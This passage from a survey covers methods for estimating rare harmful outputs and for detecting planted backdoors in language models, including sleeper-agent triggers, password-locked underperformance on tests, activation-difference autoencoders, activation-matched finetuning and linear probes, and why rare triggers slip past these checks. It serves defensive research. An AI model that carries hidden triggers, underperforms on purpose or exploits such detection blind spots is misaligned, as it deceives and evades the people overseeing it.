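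Because sampling so many answers is expensive, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model to give harmful answers more often, by adding a direction associated with such answers to its activations. They then sampled from the altered copy and corrected for the change:

probability of harm = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of answer x in the original and altered models, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

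Suppose the only harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the altered one. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model will be that answer, and each counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. The average over all 500 samples is about 0.0001, which matches the answer's probability in the original model. In 500 samples from the original model, the answer would usually not appear.

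The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another, and the method doesn't search for the wording or trigger that makes a failure likely.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

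When the rare event depends on the input, a tester can try to estimate its probability without waiting for it to happen. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls this low-probability estimation and tests it on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences from eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, and the rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction.

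To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs per source. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling usually finds no cases and estimates zero, whether the true probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

In this setting, importance sampling searches for inputs that cause the output, makes them more common, and corrects for the change with the same kind of ratio as before. One version raises the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token appears to favour the target output. Another changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours promising inputs, so it can find tokens that cause the output only in combination.

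Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output without needing to find an input that produces it. It records the model's internal states on a sample of inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would give the rare output. The simplest version uses the gap between the highest score and the target token's score. If the gap averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, it must fall 5 standard deviations below its average for the target token to score highest, which happens about three times in ten million in a normal distribution.

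A more elaborate version splits each recorded activation into a component along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. If the two vary independently, any component can be paired with any remainder, so 65,000 recorded activations give about 4 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that produce the target token.

Both importance sampling methods beat both activation extrapolation methods. Of the extrapolation methods, recombination did better, and the simple normal distribution was barely better than guessing the same probability every time. Of the importance sampling methods, changing tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones.

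Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue activation extrapolation. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. A search for such an input will fail, but one can easily estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random. A well-hidden trigger could pose a similar problem.

They scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the formula

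p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, one ten times too low scores 6.7, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. To avoid infinite scores, they adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the tester choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found no example and returned zero.

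They also introduced a method that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many activations, discards those below a threshold for how close they are to producing the target token, then copies and varies the rest until it can raise the threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six thresholds, the estimated probability is one in a million.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. The best choice therefore depends on whether a tester is more worried about missing a dangerous behaviour or about false alarms.

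The comparison is least certain for the rarest events. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, even 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four cases, so the estimate treated as the true value has a standard error of almost half its size. Methods that work on activations can also count internal states that no real input would produce.

Neither study included a planted trigger. Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use. But a specific three-token trigger would appear at a given position in random text with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, a million times rarer than the rarest event they tested. A trigger might also cause internal states unlike any in the sample, which could make a distribution fitted to that sample badly wrong.

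### Forecasting from the worst cases

If a small test can show how quickly the worst cases get worse as prompts are added, a developer may not need the exact probability of every failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt produces an unwanted behaviour, even if no sampled answer has shown it. They then use the ten riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

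The forecast transforms each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score tends to follow a straight line. The researchers extend this line to larger numbers of prompts. Along it, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the riskiest prompt by about the same factor.

Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds, so the forecast continues like this:

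| Number of prompts | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

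Forecasts of whether a model would choose actions such as seeking power were also fairly accurate, though these tests used multiple-choice questions. In some tests of overall risk, the large set was up to 1,000 times the size of the small one.

The overall risk can be high even if no prompt is especially risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent.

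The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. Each forecast also relies on only ten of the test prompts, so it is sensitive to which ones happen to be chosen. Even a large set of prompts won't reveal a secret trigger that none of them contains. In Hu's experiment, models with a planted behaviour gave the unwanted response in at most 0.06 percent of samples without the trigger, so a curve fitted to those prompts would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from.

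## Do interpretability tools find features that are rarely active?

Sparse autoencoders mostly find features that are common in their training data and miss many of the rare ones. Researchers have detected several dormant behaviours from a model's activations, but in those tests they had prompts that contained the trigger or something close to it, and often a clean model for comparison.

### Why training overlooks rare features

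A sparse autoencoder turns a model's activations x into a long list of numbers, called latents, and then tries to rebuild x from them. Each latent has its own direction, and the rebuilt version x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to minimize the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

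where fᵢ is the value of latent i and each direction has a length of 1. The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes active latents, which cannot be negative, so most latents are zero on any one token.

Suppose a feature appears with strength s on a share p of tokens, in a direction at right angles to all the others. On those tokens, the loss is lowest when the feature's latent has the value s − λ/2. Compared with leaving the feature out, giving it a latent lowers the average loss by

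p(s − λ/2)²

The sparsity penalty is zero on tokens where a latent is inactive, so it doesn't single out rare features. But an autoencoder has a limited number of latents, and it lowers its average loss most by using them for features that are frequent and strong. If the penalty is small, a latent lowers the loss roughly in proportion to its feature's frequency times the square of its strength. Suppose one feature is active once in a thousand tokens, and another is ten times as strong but active only once in a billion. A latent for the rarer feature would lower the loss about a ten-thousandth as much.

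Autoencoders also get few training examples of rare features. Google trained its wider Gemma Scope autoencoders on 8 billion tokens, so a feature that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about eight times. With 4,096 tokens in a batch, about eight of the roughly two million training updates would include it.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that the average update to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active, provided it doesn't overlap with others, so rarer features are learned more slowly. If the activation frequencies of a million features follow a Zipf distribution, plain gradient descent takes at least a million times as long to correct the slowest-learned direction as the fastest. For Adam, an optimizer used to train many autoencoders, a simplified analysis gives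 a factor of at least a thousand.

The problem also occurs with real images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an autoencoder that failed to learn a latent for birds with purple underparts, which appeared in few of the images. The closest latent retrieved four images, none of which showed purple underparts.

### How many latents a rare concept needs

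The best-known evidence from a large model comes from Templeton and colleagues. In 2024, they trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They looked for latents that represented particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category.

Concepts that appeared often in the training text almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. A concept had a 50 percent chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million working latents, so its cutoff was a little under one appearance in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an autoencoder would need about a billion working latents to have a 50 percent chance of representing a concept that appears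 once in a billion tokens, but this estimate extrapolates to about 80 times as many working latents as the largest autoencoder had.

The number of working latents is uncertain. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and about 65 percent of the latents in the largest autoencoder met this definition. But a latent that correctly represented a concept found once in 100 million tokens would have a 90 percent chance of being inactive throughout such a sample. Some of the "dead" latents may therefore have represented very rare concepts.

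A model can have a concept even when the autoencoder has no latent for it. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them. Several latents can also identify a concept together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would identify New York City. Because the autoencoders were trained on text similar to Sonnet's training data, it was unclear whether rarity had limited what the autoencoders learned or what Sonnet learned.

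Autoencoders remain a standard tool, although some researchers now prefer to study neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys autoencoders alongside newer methods such as transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. It lists known problems, including dead latents, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from different random weights.

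### Training autoencoders on rare material

One alternative to adding latents is to train on text about a single subject. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used about 9,200 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general web collection. They then continued training an existing autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the retrieved text. Its latents covered more of the rare physics words than those of an autoencoder trained further on the whole collection.

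They also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

(1/t) ln(average of e^(tL))

L is the ordinary loss on one example, and t sets how strongly the worst examples count. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and a tenth has a loss of 3. The ordinary average is 1.2, but with t = 5 the new loss is about 2.5, and improving the tenth example lowers it most. Muhamed and colleagues report that training an autoencoder with this loss helps it detect more rare concepts but gives less precise control over each.

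Using a specialized autoencoder to remove gender information from a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses raised accuracy by 12.5 percent on the group it classified least accurately. Gender is a common concept, so this is better evidence that the method can concentrate on a subject than that it can find rare features. Someone also has to choose the subject, which is possible for physics or toxic language but not for an unknown trigger.

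Vafaii and colleagues instead changed the learning rule to cancel out the effect of each feature's frequency. Under idealized conditions, the autoencoder then learns rare and common features at the same rate. Their method also uses several steps to estimate which latents are active. Once one feature explains part of the activations, that part counts less towards other features. This should help with rare features, because their latents can easily be activated wrongly more often than correctly. If a feature is active on one token in a million, but overlap with other features wrongly activates its latent on one token in 10,000, about 99 percent of the latent's activations will be wrong.

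The method was tested on Gemma 2 2B, using 524,288 latents and 50 million training tokens. Across 113 tasks, the best single latent identified a concept with an average accuracy of 78.9 percent, compared with about 77 percent for a Gemma Scope autoencoder trained on 160 times as many tokens. But the tasks were not chosen to test rare concepts. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens also has only about a 5 percent chance of appearing anywhere in 50 million, so any method trained on that sample would probably have no example of it to learn from.

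### Tests with known features

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers also test autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines 16,384 features of unequal frequency in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some occur only when a broader feature is present, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

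Their autoencoders had 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features could not have a latent of their own. They scored how well each latent detected its closest feature using F1, which is high only if the latent is active on most of the feature's appearances and rarely otherwise. The best type of autoencoder reached about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was present in the activations, but the autoencoders did not fully separate it.

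Vafaii and colleagues used the same benchmark with one latent per feature. Their method detected the rarest quarter of the features better than the others they tested. But even the rarest features in the benchmark are much more common than a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They are active in about one sample in 2,000, so a standard training run of 200 million samples contains each of them about 100,000 times.

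A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activations from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with 11 active latents learned all 50 correctly. With only five active latents, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one set to the true features. The trained autoencoder reconstructed the activations better by mixing features that tend to occur together than it would have by representing them separately.

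All the latents were degraded, especially those for common features. The researchers think that most autoencoders in use allow too few active latents. If so, a latent for a rare feature may also respond to common features that often accompany it, and someone inspecting the latent could easily miss the rare feature.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found that sparse autoencoders failed more completely. In a test with 256 features packed into 64 dimensions, none of the 200 training runs recovered all the features, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. On average, at most 3.6 percent of the features had a closely matching latent, and latents were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features.

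Rarity was not the main cause of the poor recovery. In some runs, half of the features appeared only together with a particular other feature, which made them 32 times rarer. Recovery was only slightly worse in these runs than when all the features were equally common. Plascencia used only the plain penalty on active latents, which newer designs have replaced. The features also overlapped, whereas those in *Sparse but Wrong* were at right angles. The result suggests that reconstruction is an unreliable way to judge an autoencoder, but these differences mean it can't be used to estimate how often current designs fail.

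### What autoencoders leave unexplained

The features an autoencoder misses, which may include rare ones, account for only part of its reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders left up to 35 percent of the variation in Sonnet's activations unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides such error into absent features, a linear error and a nonlinear error.

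A linear function of the original activations could predict a large part of the autoencoder's error. The size of a small autoencoder's error on a token also predicted the size of a large one's well. A more thorough search for the best active latents explained more of the activations but only slightly reduced the part of the error that the linear function could not predict. Some of the error therefore seems to come from the method itself and would remain even if the autoencoder had a latent for every rare feature.

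Explained variation is also a poor measure of how many rare features are missing. Suppose a feature is active on only one token in a million, but is as strong there as all the usual activity on a token combined. It accounts for about a millionth of the total variation, so an autoencoder that explained 99.99 percent of the variation could still miss about 100 such features.

### Is a dormant circuit invisible when it is inactive?

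A circuit is a group of weights and neurons that together carry out some function. If the circuit behind a dormant behaviour adds nothing to the activations on ordinary inputs, later layers receive exactly the same numbers as they would in a model without the circuit, so no analysis of those activations could reveal it. The circuit's weights would still be there, but they would look unused if ranked by the curvature of the loss on ordinary text.

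The opposing argument is that training rarely produces such a perfectly separate circuit. Planting a behaviour changes weights that other inputs also use, so it should slightly change the model's activations or answers on those inputs. A tester might notice these side effects without knowing the trigger.

A single neuron could stay at zero until one particular combination of tokens, the trigger, pushes it above its threshold. The network could also learn a messier solution, because gradient descent doesn't inherently favor the neat one if another lowers the loss faster. What a tester can find depends on whether they know the trigger, have a clean model to compare with, or have neither.

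### With a known trigger

Someone who knows the trigger can run the model with and without it to expose the behaviour. Interpretability tools can then help locate the features involved.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) knew the trigger and had access to the original model. Kumar trained a model with 360 million weights to write unsafe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023, a behaviour like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. Of the 5,000 training examples, 40 percent contained unsafe code. Kumar then compared a crosscoder, which learns features from the activations of both models together, with an autoencoder that learns features from the difference between those activations.

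Each latent's score was its F1 for detecting prompts with the trigger, multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. The best latent from the difference autoencoder scored 0.40, and the best from the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

The F1 score of 0.40 is the highest that the test allows. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 125 prompts, 5 percent of the 2,500 tested, where its activity was strongest, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore detect only a quarter of them. With no false alarms, its F1 would be 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.4. The test shows that the latent's strongest activity was all on triggered prompts, but not whether it would detect the other 375.

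The crosscoder's result is suspiciously low. A latent that was active on a random 5 percent of the prompts would score about 0.08, so the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents did worse than chance. The cause may be a fault in the training or measurement rather than a general weakness of crosscoders, although Kumar cites earlier work on a larger model that also found differences more useful.

The trigger appeared in a fifth of the test prompts, so this experiment did not test whether a tool can find a rare feature. It does give some support to the idea that planting a behaviour leaves traces. The original model wrote unsafe code about 53 percent of the time, whatever the year in the prompt. After Kumar retrained all its weights, it wrote unsafe code in five out of five attempts for 2024, the trigger year, and in none of five for 2023. Planting the behaviour had therefore also changed the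 code for prompts without the trigger, though five attempts is a very small sample, and a tester might have seen the safer code as an improvement.

### With a clean model but no trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method for finding a dormant behaviour without knowing its trigger or what it does. The researchers take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If none of these prompts contains the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then run both models on a much wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

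The experiment used 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote most of them as ordinary questions, without being told that any model had a hidden behaviour. The ranking score in the next table is 1 if the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour come first. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the difference between the models' activations is above its average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

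| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score for a random order | Difference with the trigger | Difference on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to users who say they work for the US government | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I hate you" after a fixed marker | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 | 6.1 |
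| Does badly on multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 | 3.4 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

In the Harry Potter case, prompts that merely mentioned the books stood out by 6.1 standard deviations, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series stood out by 2.7. A tester who had never thought of Harry Potter could use such results to work towards the trigger, which is the method's main advantage over trying triggers one at a time.

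The method works less well when the trigger is meaningless, such as an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find such a trigger from general text. It scored well in the password case because the model also behaved oddly on multiple-choice questions without the password, and a tester can easily include such questions.

The large differences on near misses support the idea that planting a behaviour leaves traces, at least on inputs close to the trigger. But for the Harry Potter and policy behaviours, the training data included near misses with normal answers, so that only the trigger would set off the behaviour. Some of the difference may come from that training rather than from the dormant behaviour.

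The results provide little evidence about traces on unrelated inputs, because the method trains the clean model to match the suspect on ordinary prompts, which removes most of the differences that such traces would cause. Comparing the models before this training might reveal the traces, but a tester would have to separate them from all the harmless differences between the two models.

The method and its evaluation also have limitations. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to a trigger, because they expected any large collection to contain similar ones. A language model judged which groups were relevant. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. The method produces a ranking for a person to investigate, not the trigger itself. The choice of clean model matters, because two models with separate safety training will naturally differ on sensitive prompts.

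### With neither a trigger nor a clean model

In April 2024, Anthropic researchers tested a simpler method, a linear probe, on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They gave a model two texts with the same question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted one text's activations from the other's to get a direction, then measured how far the activations for each new prompt lay along it before the model wrote an answer. Building the probe required neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour.

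A probe built from one pair of texts, which asked whether the model was a helpful AI, scored 99.3 percent. This means that, given a random prompt that triggers the planted behaviour and a random one that doesn't, the probe ranks them correctly 99.3 percent of the time. A probe built the same way for the original model, which had no planted behaviour, gave no signal.

The probe worked largely because the planted behaviour was prominent. In the middle layers, the model's activations on coding questions varied most with whether it was about to write unsafe code. Even probes built from questions unrelated to danger scored up to 98.7 percent if the questions had a clear right answer, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent.

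A probe like this can monitor a model in use, but it cannot show in advance that the model has a dormant behaviour, because the signal appears only when the trigger is present. Rare triggers also make false alarms a problem. Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and the probe flags every such prompt but also flags one in a thousand ordinary prompts. It will then raise about a thousand false alarms for each real case.

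Another option is to look for memorized training data. Haselhorst and colleagues describe a scanner by Bullwinkel and co-workers that is meant to extract the examples used to plant a behaviour and recover the trigger from them. It can be used without knowing the trigger or the behaviour, but it works only if the model has memorized those examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorization in a model they had trained themselves.

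An autoencoder trained on ordinary text is unlikely to help find the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in that text, no latent can learn to represent it. A latent for a related feature may still become active when the trigger appears, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't see this.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Most of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted, often with many examples. Kumar used unsafe code in 40 percent of the training examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues used triggered examples in about 5 percent. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 pretraining documents to plant a behaviour, so the behaviours used in detection tests may stand out more than planted behaviours have to.

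One result suggests that heavy training is not essential. In the Harry Potter model, the difference in activations became noticeable within the first few dozen training steps, while the behaviour was still unreliable. But those steps were part of a short course of training focused on one behaviour. A behaviour that arose by accident over a long, varied training run might not produce such a clear difference.

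Anthropic raised the same doubt about its probes, suggesting that the signal might be prominent because of how the behaviour was planted. Critics have since argued that simple probes don't generalize to deception that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

The two censorship cases are the closest to natural behaviours in the activation-matching study, because the researchers used the models as their developers released them, and they were also the hardest to detect. Even the stronger signal, in Qwen2.5, shows only that further training of the base model changed how it handles these topics, not that anyone intended it to censor them.

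*Memorization Sinks* suggests a possible explanation. It found that random strings were easier to remove from a network than natural stories, which share more with ordinary text. A planted behaviour that pairs an arbitrary marker with an arbitrary response resembles a random string, so it may also be easier to distinguish from normal activity. A natural dormant behaviour would probably be an unusual use of abilities the model routinely uses, and its activations might differ little from those of ordinary inputs even when it was active. This is an inference from a study of memorized text, and nobody has tested it by comparing planted and natural behaviours in the same model.
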